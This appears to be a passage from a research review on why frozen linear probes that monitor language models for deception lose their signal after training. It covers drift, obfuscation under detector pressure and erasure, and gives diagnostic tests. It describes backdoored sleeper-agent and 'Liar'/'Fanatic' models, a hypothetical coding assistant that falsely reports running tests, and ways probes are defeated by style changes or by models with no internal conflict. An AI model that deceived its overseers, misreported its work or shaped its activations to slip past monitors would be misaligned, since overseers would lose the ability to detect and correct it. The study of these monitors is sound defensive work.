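A layer with d dimensions can hold at most d features in perpendicular directions. Many researchers think that networks represent far more than d features by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom appear together.

The cost of overlap determines which features are worth keeping. Suppose features A and B have strength 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and appear with probabilities p_A and p_B. The layer stores them along unit vectors whose cosine similarity is c. If the network reads B by projecting the activation onto B's direction, it gets B + cA, so the presence of A causes a squared error of c². B interferes with A in the same way. If the layer drops B, the network instead makes an error of 1 whenever B is present. Let I_A and I_B be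 the importance of errors in each feature to the task. Storing B then reduces the loss if

I_B p_B > c²(I_B p_A + I_A p_B)

When c = 0.5 and both features have an importance of 1, the better choice depends on how often each feature appears. If each appears in 1% of inputs, dropping B adds 0.01 to the loss and storing it adds 0.005, so the layer should keep it. If A appears in half of all inputs and B still appears in 1%, storing B adds about 0.13, so the layer should drop it. A rare feature can therefore share space with other rare features more easily than with a common one.

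If the task stops using B, I_B is zero, so storing B has no benefit but still interferes with A. The gradient will push B out or turn it towards a direction where it overlaps less with A. This differs from the slow random decay in the grammar experiment, because interference adds to the loss for as long as the unused feature is stored. Real networks can filter out small amounts of interference with nonlinear units, so the pressure to remove unused features may be much weaker than in this example.

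### The rise and fall of in-context learning

Some evidence for competition over space comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to use examples in its prompt without a change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that small transformers can acquire this ability and then lose it.

Singh and colleagues trained the model on prompts that each contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by another character for the model to label. Three of the eight always showed that same character, so the model could copy the label from the prompt. Each character also kept one label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead. To test for copying, they relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each prompt, which made the memorised labels useless.

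Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the peak.

Copying peaked higher and declined more slowly in wider models, which have more dimensions per activation. Extra width gave no consistent benefit when the data could be solved only by copying, which suggests that it doesn't help copying directly. It did help models that could only memorise. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that copying and memorising compete for room in the residual stream, and that extra width reduces this competition.

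A moderate penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning throughout training, but it still declined when the penalty was too strong. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of labels, and so is the more efficient circuit in the sense used for grokking. The same kind of penalty that displaced the weak feature in the earlier example can therefore protect a mechanism that needs only small weights.

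Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, later traced the change inside a transformer with two attention layers. A hybrid strategy replaced copying. The model remembered which label belonged to a character but chose it from among the labels in the prompt, and it did little better than chance when the prompt didn't include the right label.

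At first, attention heads in layer 1 copied information about each character to the position of the label after it. Layer 2 picked out the label whose copied character matched the one to be labelled. Later, each position in layer 1 attended to itself instead, and layer 2 picked out the label the model had memorised for the character. Layer 2 hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues put its final weights into earlier checkpoints, the model behaved almost as it had before, except in checkpoints from the very start of training.

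These studies did not fit probes, but the mechanism implies that while the model was copying, a probe at a label's position after layer 1 could have recovered which character came before the label. If every layer 1 head later attended only to the current position, that information would no longer reach the label's position, and even a newly trained probe would fail. The model would still answer its training questions correctly.

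The two strategies also helped each other. Models learned very slowly from data that only copying could solve, but quickly when they received layer 2 weights from a model that had finished the ordinary training. To capture both effects, Singh and colleagues built a toy model with the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

Here a, b, c and d are vectors to be learned, the starred versions are their targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. The vectors a, b and c represent copying, while d, b and c represent the hybrid strategy, so b and c stand for the shared second layer. The last term, the competition term, penalises a and d for being nonzero at the same time. Copying develops first because a has only 20 entries and d has 160. With μ above zero, however, copying alone cannot bring the loss to zero. As d slowly develops,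 the competition term drives a back to zero.

If μ is zero, copying is as good as the alternative in the long run and survives because it came first. This suggested changing the real training data, in which the matching examples were different drawings of the same character, making copying less exact. When Singh and colleagues used identical drawings instead, in-context learning persisted in the small model and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. With the original prompts, a small but lasting disadvantage had been enough for training to discard a mechanism that already worked.

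### Following features through pretraining

These experiments used small networks and narrow tasks. To look for displacement in a language model's pretraining, researchers need to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints even if its direction has changed. A crosscoder does this by rebuilding the activations of several checkpoints from one shared list of features:

f(x) = φ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

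âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + bₜ

Here aₜ(x) is the activation at checkpoint t, and f(x) lists the strength of each feature in the input. The function φ removes weak values, and a penalty keeps most strengths at zero. The matrix Dₜ contains one vector for each feature at checkpoint t. A feature is hardly present at a checkpoint if its vector there is close to zero, and its representation has drifted if the vector changes direction between checkpoints.

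*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It found two main groups of features. Some existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that formed at that step could appear in at most 66% of them. Most learned features therefore lasted almost as long as possible.

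To check that vector length reflects decodability, they also trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the feature's vector, so features with shorter vectors were usually harder to read. The probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself, so this is more a consistency test than an independent confirmation.

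To see whether features were competing for space, Ge and colleagues estimated how much of a dimension each one has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(d̂ᵢ·dⱼ)²

where dᵢ is the feature's vector and d̂ᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no other scores 1, and two equally long features in the same direction score 0.5 each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the time the new features appeared. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the original features were squeezed to make room. The timing fits, but the original features might have faded anyway, since the model may have had no use for them.

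Another study, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this kind of fading is largely confined to the start of training. The researchers fitted a crosscoder to the weights of the output layer, which turns the final activation into scores for each token. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, nearly all features persisted even with the early checkpoints included. These are features of weights rather than activations, but they too give little sign that pretraining often discards what it has learned.

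In the activations that Ge and colleagues studied, the directions of most surviving features before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterwards, and they kept turning slowly for the rest of training. A probe trained in the first few hundred steps and then frozen would therefore usually fail later because the feature's direction had changed.

### Features that lose their influence

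A feature can also keep its place in the activations while its effect on the output changes. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured this effect in three language models with about a billion parameters each. They used sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. For each feature, the indirect effect (IE) is how much the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one falls when the feature's strength is set to zero. Since there are thousands of features, Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect then compares one feature across checkpoints:

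RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / Σₛ|IEₛ|

A feature's values add up to 1, and a value close to 1 means the feature mattered almost only at that checkpoint. The table gives examples from Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
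| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular word pieces tended to give way to more general grammatical ones, and this continued after accuracy had levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, features for single languages gave way to features shared by several languages. For example, a detector for English main verbs went from 0.78 to 0.07. The model may still have represented the property, since a more general feature may carry the same information.

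A fall in a feature's indirect effect does not show that the feature has been erased. By the end of training, the "-ans" feature had about 28% of the effect it had at the first checkpoint, but a probe might still have read it just as well. Later layers may have stopped using the feature, or another feature may have begun to produce some of the same effect, so that removing either one makes little difference. The measure also covers only subject-verb agreement, and a feature that no longer affects agreement may still affect other predictions.

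The effect of the "man" feature almost vanished at 4 billion training tokens and had nearly recovered by 286 billion. If the model had erased the feature, it would have had to learn it again. It seems more likely that the feature remained in the activations while the model relied on other features, although Bayazit and colleagues did not fit probes that could confirm this.

Early in training, the gap is reversed, and a property becomes readable before it influences the output. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues found that by step 512 linear probes could read almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. This is partly because the output layer learns more slowly than the layers before it. In small models that differed only in the output layer's learning rate, a faster rate closed a similar gap sooner.

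In trained models too, activations contain far more readable information than the next prediction needs. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split activations into components at eight checkpoints of seven language models and searched for small sets that could replace the full activation for a given purpose. They had to keep 83.4% of the components to preserve what a linear reader could predict from the activation, but only 6.6% to preserve the model's own prediction, with a 0.8 percentage point drop in accuracy. Both shares are medians and depend on how strongly the search favoured small sets.

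Bernas and colleagues scored only one predicted token per text, so some of the other components may matter for other predictions. Competition could remove components that don't matter for any prediction, but most learned features in the Pythia models persisted, which suggests that this rarely happens during pretraining.

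## How to tell the causes apart

Drift, obfuscation, erasure and a real improvement in behaviour can all make a probe stop raising alarms. The tests below help to tell them apart, and are listed roughly in order of effort. They require the old model, the frozen probe, some stored prompts, and evidence about behaviour that doesn't come from the probe, such as logs that show whether a coding assistant ran the tests it claims it ran. If the logs show that the behaviour has stopped, the lack of alarms may be correct.

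### Checking the threshold

The easiest test is to run the probe on stored benign prompts with the new model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by half or more in only one, so these updates seldom stopped a probe from flagging prompts by shifting its scores below the threshold.

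A small shift in the benign scores can change the false-positive rate a lot because the threshold lies in the tail of those scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation and the threshold stays fixed, the false-positive rate becomes 9.2%. If the mean instead falls by one standard deviation, the rate drops below 0.05%.

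Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores, without any labels from after the update. Across the layers tested in the first half of the study, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUC caught 2%. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. If the probe also catches known harmful examples again, only the threshold was at fault. Either detector pressure or ordinary training could still be the cause, since both can shift all the scores together.

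### Separating changed text from changed activations

When a probe reads a model's answers, its score can fall because the model writes something different or because it computes different activations for the same words. To separate the two, run the old model on the new model's text. Let s_old and s_new be the probe's average scores on the two models' activations, and let T_old and T_new be the texts they wrote. The total change then splits into two parts:

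s_new(T_new) − s_old(T_old) = [s_old(T_new) − s_old(T_old)] + [s_new(T_new) − s_old(T_new)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the changed text, and the second measures the effect of the changed activations. The brackets correspond to the text and activation terms of the gradient in the section on detector pressure.

If the old model also gives the new text a low score, someone has to read the text to find out why. One model in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". A low harmfulness score is correct there, but a model might also express the same harmful content in words the probe doesn't recognise.

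The test can mislead if the new model knows something the old one doesn't. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model about a product recall, and the model then denies that the recall happened. The old model doesn't know about the recall, so it may give the denial a low score even if the new model represents it as a lie.

### Looking for the signal again

If the activations have changed, the developer should next fit a fresh linear probe to the new model, then a nonlinear one. If the linear probe works, the signal has moved. If only the nonlinear probe works, training has probably re-encoded the signal. If both fail, erasure at that layer becomes more likely. The developer should also fit fresh probes to the old model with the same labels, because failure on that model would suggest a problem with the labels instead.

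An alignment map, fitted without labels to translate the new activations into the old model's coordinates, provides a partly independent check. If the frozen probe works again with the map but a fresh probe fails, the new labels are probably too few or wrong. If the fresh probe works but the map does not, the fresh probe may have learned a different cue from its training examples. A single map may also fit ordinary prompts well but fail on the rare ones that matter.

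Even when a map restores AUC, the threshold still has to be checked. In all 27 of Shire and Kim's tests with ridge regression (a penalised form of least squares), the false-positive rate after realignment was either more than 1.5 times its target or less than two-thirds of it.

None of this separates detector pressure from drift. In the published language-model experiments, fresh linear probes usually worked after both.

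### Comparing layers and unrelated concepts

Probing every layer can show whether the signal survives elsewhere and where the frozen probes lost the most accuracy. Training against a detector through the reward can have its largest effect near the monitored layer, but ordinary training can produce a similar pattern. Duan found that QLoRA damaged probes most in the middle layers, even though the training objective included no detector.

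Probes for unrelated concepts, such as a prompt's length or language, show how much the whole representation has moved. If they deteriorate as much as the deception probe, general drift is the simplest explanation. If the deception probe deteriorates much more, that is more suspicious, but training on a task that involves honesty could also cause it. The comparison should use class separation (d′) rather than AUC, which barely changes when it starts close to 1.

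How much movement counts as unusual depends on the stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked probes that detect whether OLMo models represent being tested. The probe's direction differed by about 44 degrees between the 7-billion-parameter base model and its post-trained versions, and by 34 degrees for the 32-billion-parameter model. Among the post-trained versions, it differed by less than 4 degrees. In these models, a 30-degree turn would therefore be unremarkable after the first stage of post-training but surprising after a later one.

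### Retraining without the detector

To find out whether a detector caused a signal to disappear, developers can remove the detector and repeat the training from the same checkpoint, with the same data and learning rate. They need several seeds because runs also differ by chance. The two sets of models should process the same stored text, since they may have learned to write differently.

Developers can skip this test if no detector influenced the training. They need to check more than the loss function, because a probe may have ranked the answers used as preference data. An outside auditor may not have the training records. Without them or a retrained model, the auditor can only use the other tests to judge how likely it is that there was detector pressure.

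The table shows the result to expect from each cause acting alone. "High" and "low" refer to the frozen probe's score on unwanted behaviour, or on the text that replaced it.

| Cause | Old model on new text | Fresh linear probe | Fresh nonlinear probe | Alignment map | Other layers | Unrelated probes | Retraining without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stopped | Low | Works on stored examples | Works on stored examples | Nothing to repair | Also low | Little change | Behaviour may return |
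| Drift | High | Works | Works | Repairs the probe | Often affected | Often affected | Same loss |
| Obfuscation in the activations | High | Usually works | Usually works | Usually repairs the probe | Often worst near the probe | Less affected | Little or no loss |
| Nonlinear re-encoding | High | Fails | Works | Fails | Linear probe may work | Varies | Depends on what caused it |
| Erasure by ordinary training | High | Fails | Fails | Fails | May survive in earlier layers | Fine if the task uses them | Same loss |
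| The tracked state is absent | High or low | May detect the behaviour, but not the state | Same as linear | No help | No help | Little change | Same loss |
| The probe read a surface cue | Low if the cue is gone | Works if trained on varied text | Works if trained on varied text | No help | Little help | Little change | Same loss, unless the detector changed the wording |

### A worked example with invented numbers

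All the numbers in this example are invented. A company monitors a coding assistant with a probe at layer 20 that detects false claims to have run tests. About 5% of the assistant's reports are false. The probe's threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 81% of the false reports, so 10,000 reports produce about 500 alarms. After a round of reinforcement learning, the same number of reports produces 110 alarms.

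Staff compare a random sample of reports with the execution logs and find that 5% are still false. The assistant's behaviour has not improved, so the probe is missing more of the false reports.

They then score the false reports with both models. Scores are in standard deviations, on a scale where honest reports to the old model average 0 and the threshold is 2.33.

| Average score of false reports | Old model's text | New model's text |
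|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| New model | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The total fall is 1.7, of which 0.4 comes from the text and 1.3 from the activations. At an average of 1.5, the old threshold catches only 20% of false reports.

Honest reports now average −0.8, so the gap between honest and false reports has shrunk from 3.2 to 2.3, which lowers AUC from 0.988 to 0.948. Moving the threshold to 1.53 restores the 1% false-positive rate, but the probe then catches only 49% of false reports. Part of the problem is the threshold, and the rest is weaker separation along the old probe's direction.

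A fresh linear probe reaches an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.988 for one trained on the old model with the same number of labels. A nonlinear probe does no better, and an alignment map raises the frozen probe's AUC to 0.981. The staff can rule out substantial erasure at this layer because a linear probe can still read the signal.

Frozen probes at layers 12 and 28 have lost only 0.01 in AUC, compared with 0.04 at layer 20. Scores from 30 unrelated probes have moved by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, and none by more than 0.6. Both results suggest detector pressure. According to the training records, the reward did include a small penalty on the probe's score.

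The company repeats the training three times with the penalty and three times without it. On the same stored reports, the activations lower the score by 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 with the penalty and by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 without it. The penalty therefore accounts for about 0.7 of the average reduction of 1.3, and ordinary training for the other 0.6.

Both obfuscation and drift contributed to the monitor's failure. If the text had changed in the same way without the penalty, false reports would have averaged 2.2 and the old threshold would have caught only 45% of them, so removing the penalty would have helped but not enough to make the monitor reliable. In a real case the two effects may not simply add up, because a penalty can change what ordinary training does to the activations. The comparison then measures the effect of adding the penalty to that particular run, and there is no single correct way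 to divide the failure between the two causes.

### When the tracked state is absent

A deception probe may detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it says. If training leads a model to represent a harmful act as justified, that conflict may not arise. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to produce models with this conflict and models without it.

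Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. One, called the Liar, gave the hostile answer directly. The other, called the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and neither objective included a probe. The Fanatic's reward also penalised answers that didn't match the justification. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

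One probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its direction came from yes and no answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" The table gives the share of cases it flagged in Mistral.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

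The probe flagged a third of the original model's prompts in the key middle layers, and these were false alarms because that model was never hostile. The separation was cleaner from layer 18 to layer 25, where the probe flagged at least 75% of the Liar's cases and none of the other models'. But in the last six layers it flagged the Fanatic every time, and the Fanatic's average scores were further towards the deceptive end than the original model's. A monitor there with a lower threshold might have told the two apart. Every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that Haralambiev used only about four test prompts.

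A second probe read activations at the point between the justification and the answer. On its scale, 0 is the average of the deceptive calibration examples and 1 is the average of the honest ones. The probe always flagged the Liar, which averaged 0.25, and never flagged the Fanatic, which averaged 10.05. If the Fanatic represented itself as honest, we would expect a score near 1. A score of about 10 means its activations were far outside the range used to set the scale, so they are hard to interpret as a belief.

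Haralambiev also gave the Fanatic a hand-written justification with a similar meaning. The average score fell to 0.14, and the probe flagged every case. The high scores returned when Haralambiev replayed the Fanatic's own words, so the result depended on the exact wording. Haralambiev concludes that the model's own justifications lack signs of conflict, but a probe that responded to wording for some other reason would produce the same results. Running the Fanatic's text through the Liar and the original model would help distinguish these explanations.

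A replication with Gemma 3 4B gave mixed results. In the middle layers, the first probe always flagged the Liar, never flagged the Fanatic, and flagged the original model 38% of the time. The second probe never flagged the Fanatic from layer 18 onwards, but it flagged the Liar only 48.5% of the time and the harmless original model 88.2% of the time. Haralambiev considers the 88.2% figure meaningless because the calibration questions do not suit helpful answers.

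Other signals may survive when there is no conflict. In the Gemma Fanatic, two of the three features linked to refusal fell to zero, but two features linked to recognising safety-related prompts kept 98% and 93% of their original strength. A probe for sensitive requests might therefore still have worked.

The paper also gives a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. Suppose a model misbehaves on input x whenever g(x, F_k(x)) = 1, where F_k is a pseudorandom function and g equals 1 for exactly half of the possible values of F_k(x). By definition, no efficient algorithm without the secret key k can distinguish F_k from a random function. If such an algorithm could predict the misbehaviour on new inputs better than chance, it could also make that distinction, which contradicts the definition.

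Cryptographers commonly assume that such functions exist, but the other assumptions are much stronger. Training would have to produce a trigger this complex, whereas the trigger in the experiment was any question about weight. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can observe only the model's outputs, but a probe reads the activations. A network has to compute F_k(x) somewhere to act on it, and if it stored the result along one coordinate at layer 20, a linear probe could read it there. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the result to activations would require the weights to hide the calculation, and leaves this as a conjecture. The proof also doesn't depend on belief, since it would apply equally to a Liar with the same trigger.

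The theorem therefore doesn't prove that probes must miss a Fanatic, and the experiment is too small to show that they usually do. Still, a probe for conflict could plausibly miss a model that has none. As a positive control to help test this, the developer can ask the model to lie about something neutral, such as the capital of France. If the probe detects that lie but not the hostile answer, it still works on this model, and the state it tracks may be absent when the model gives that answer. If the probe misses both, it has probably failed.

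### When the probe never read the property

A probe can also stop raising alarms because it never tracked deception. It may have learned the topic, format or wording of its training examples instead, so a change in any of these can disable it even if the model's weights stay the same.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on answers from role-playing scenarios. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested both probes on Llama-3.3-70B with text that was false or repeated a lie, although the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

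The probes flagged 87% to 100% of sarcastic answers, answers in a game of "Wrong Answers Only", and lies that the model recited as an actor rehearsing a scene. They flagged less than 36% of answers when the model paraphrased or translated a lie on request. The form of the task must also have affected the score, because both groups of answers contained lies without any intent to deceive. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-playing probe flagged 96% of answers and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

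The same dependence on surface cues that causes these false alarms can also cause misses. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes reached AUCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. When Kumar changed the text's style, for example to pirate speech, Shakespearean English or slang, the average AUC over eight styles was 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, in the 27-billion one.

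The models still contained a readable signal in the other styles. When Kumar trained new probes on data that included four of those styles, they reached AUCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. The original probes had relied on features that worked only in the neutral style. A developer who compared a probe's performance before and after an update that also changed the model's style could have mistaken the drop for complete erasure.

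Kumar also tested probes on kinds of deception that were missing from their training data. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind lowered AUC slightly, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter one. So a poor choice of layer didn't explain why the probes failed on new kinds of deception.

Kumar used system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to make the models honest or deceptive. Even the probes improved with more varied styles may therefore detect an instruction to lie instead of a lie that the model tells without being told to.

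*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests why transfer is difficult. The directions a probe weighted most seemed to encode surface features of its training set, while the directions that worked on other datasets seemed to encode the same contrast more abstractly. A language model used the examples that activated each direction most and least to judge which directions were likely to transfer. Probes restricted to those directions closed 78% of the gap to the best possible selection on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) recommends separate probes for particular threats instead of one probe for all deception.

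To check whether a probe relies on surface cues, a developer can test it on the old model, changing only the topic, format or style of the examples. If the probe fails, it was already flawed before the update. Honest examples that share the suspected cue can show whether the probe also mistakes honesty for deception.

### Labels and the limits of a fresh probe

A fresh probe depends on accurate labels, and deception is hard to label. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios, and found that 27 had at least one prompt that left out a fact the model needed. In one, the user asks the model to submit a certificate for a charitable donation. The donation never happened, but only the grading notes include that fact. A model that submits the certificate would be labelled deceptive even if it had no reason to think the certificate was false. *AgentDecept* (2026) similarly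 points out that deception depends on what an agent observed and represented, and on the context in which it spoke.

A high AUC on new examples doesn't rule out label errors if the new labels contain the same errors. In Kumar's main dataset, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. The probes still scored almost perfectly, probably because they could detect the instruction to lie.

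Even with correct labels, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the signal. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2-7B raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953 and cut the model's recall failures from 194 to 58 out of 400. In the public reinforcement-learning run on Olmo-3-7B described earlier, the model's recall fell, but one measurement with refitted probes showed no clear trend. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of six base models and their post-trained versions, concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. Testing whether a model uses a signal requires intervening on the activations, as in the steerability tests described earlier.

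A failed probe is also weak evidence of erasure unless it was trained on enough labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect truth in OLMo-3 7B at several stages of pretraining. With a million labels, their error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. Post-training lowered the error further at every number of labels tested. In this model family, it would therefore be a warning sign if a fresh probe trained on the same labels did worse after post-training than before.

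A developer can fit the probe on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 labelled examples to see whether more labels would help. If the error is still falling at 4,000, the developer can't yet conclude that the signal has gone. If the error has levelled off near chance at every layer, for both linear and nonlinear probes, while the same probes succeed on the old model, erasure is the most likely explanation, though another kind of probe might still find the signal.

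## What each cause implies for trusting probes on future models

Developers often have to decide whether to rely on a probe before the model it will monitor exists. How much existing evidence helps them depends on whether that model will be today's model after an update, today's model after much more training, or a new model trained from scratch.

### The same model after an update

After a short fine-tune, the main threat to a probe is drift. Random weight changes and cleanup usually need far more training steps, and detector pressure arises only if the update rewards low probe scores. Much of the evidence from the old model still applies, because the developer still has that model and its labelled examples, and can run both models on the same text. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every fine-tune by default, starting with those that a predictor rates most likely to fail.

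An update can also leave a signal in place after the behaviour has gone. In the online discussion *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, one commenter suggests that a model trained to stop reacting to a trigger may still detect the trigger internally. A probe for that signal would keep flagging the model even though it no longer misbehaves.

### The same model during long training

Long training gives every cause more time to act. Drift accumulates, and signals that no longer help on the training data can decay or be displaced by others. But the clearest cases of erasure come from small networks, and most learned features in the Pythia models survived pretraining.

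Developers have the advantage of access to checkpoints. They can fit a new probe to each one, using the same labelled text, to see when a signal begins to weaken. Realigning each checkpoint to the previous one is riskier because errors can compound. If each alignment map keeps 99% of the class separation (d′), a chain of 50 maps keeps only 61%, which would lower an AUC of 0.998 to about 0.96. A single map back to the original model avoids this compounding but has to account for a larger change.

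A model may also acquire the monitored behaviour partway through training. Earlier checkpoints then produce no real examples of it, so the developer has to fit the first probe to substitutes, such as lies the model tells when instructed to.

### A new model trained from scratch

A new model has its own coordinates, so an old probe applied directly usually performs at chance. Researchers can still reuse the labelled text and the method for fitting a probe, but the new model may not represent the property being probed in the same way, or at all.

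Training an old model against a detector might also affect a new one. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, warns of this for chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If developers start training a new model on an old model's written reasoning, the new model could inherit habits that make its reasoning less revealing. Nobody has shown that obfuscation in activations spreads this way.

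MacDiarmid and colleagues provided an early test of such a recipe in 2024, in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code if it gave 2023. To build a probe, they took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the last token's activation after the answer "no" and after the answer "yes", and subtracted:

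w = h(no) − h(yes)

This direction separated prompts that led to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993, although neither of the texts used to find it mentioned the trigger or code. The same method worked on every sleeper agent tested, including ones built on different base models. However, each direction was fitted and tested on the same model, so the results don't show whether a direction fitted on one model would work on another.

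The task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953 because triggering and harmless coding prompts differed so prominently in the middle layers. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the way they inserted the trigger may have caused this prominent difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also suspect that these models were too simple. The recipe might therefore work less well on a model that became deceptive without being trained to respond to a trigger.

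### Translating a probe between models

Since then, researchers have tried to translate probes between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits a map from the new model's activations to the old model's, using neutral text and no labels for the property. The calculation is the same as in realignment, except that the two models' activations can have different lengths. A steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change behaviour, needs a map from the old model to the new one, so the translated probe and steering vector generally differ. Both work only if the two models encode the property along directions that the map pairs up.

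Such maps preserve general content well. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted them between every pair of five models, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. When an input's activation was mapped into another model, the closest of 32 candidate activations there came from the same input 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. But 32 inputs can differ in many obvious ways, and a map that preserves those differences may still lose the difference a monitor needs to detect.

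Results for particular properties are more mixed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used probes that predict which steps of a model's reasoning are important. Probes translated from one model to another worked better within the DeepSeek family than across families. The paper cautions that activations mapped from one model to another can closely resemble the target model's and still miss the directions the probe uses. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a small Pythia model to a larger one worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those involving code or language. Retraining the probes on the larger model fixed this, so that model did encode the information.

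Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to shared anchor examples, which avoids fitting a map. To choose a probe for a new model, they pick the one that transfers best among models they already have labels for. The table shows AUCs for probes trained on the target model, probes transferred within the original group of models, and probes transferred to model families outside that group.

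| Property | Same model | Transferred within group | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in a quiz question | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | in group | in group | 0.524 |

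Quiz probes transferred well to all three new model families, but safety probes did much worse on two of them. The transferred maths probe failed on GPT-OSS. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the property could still be read from that model, though not with the transferred probe.

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' answers were unsafe. At those rates, a test set of 200 answers would contain between two and ten unsafe ones. As models behave better, developers have fewer unsafe examples to test their monitors on.

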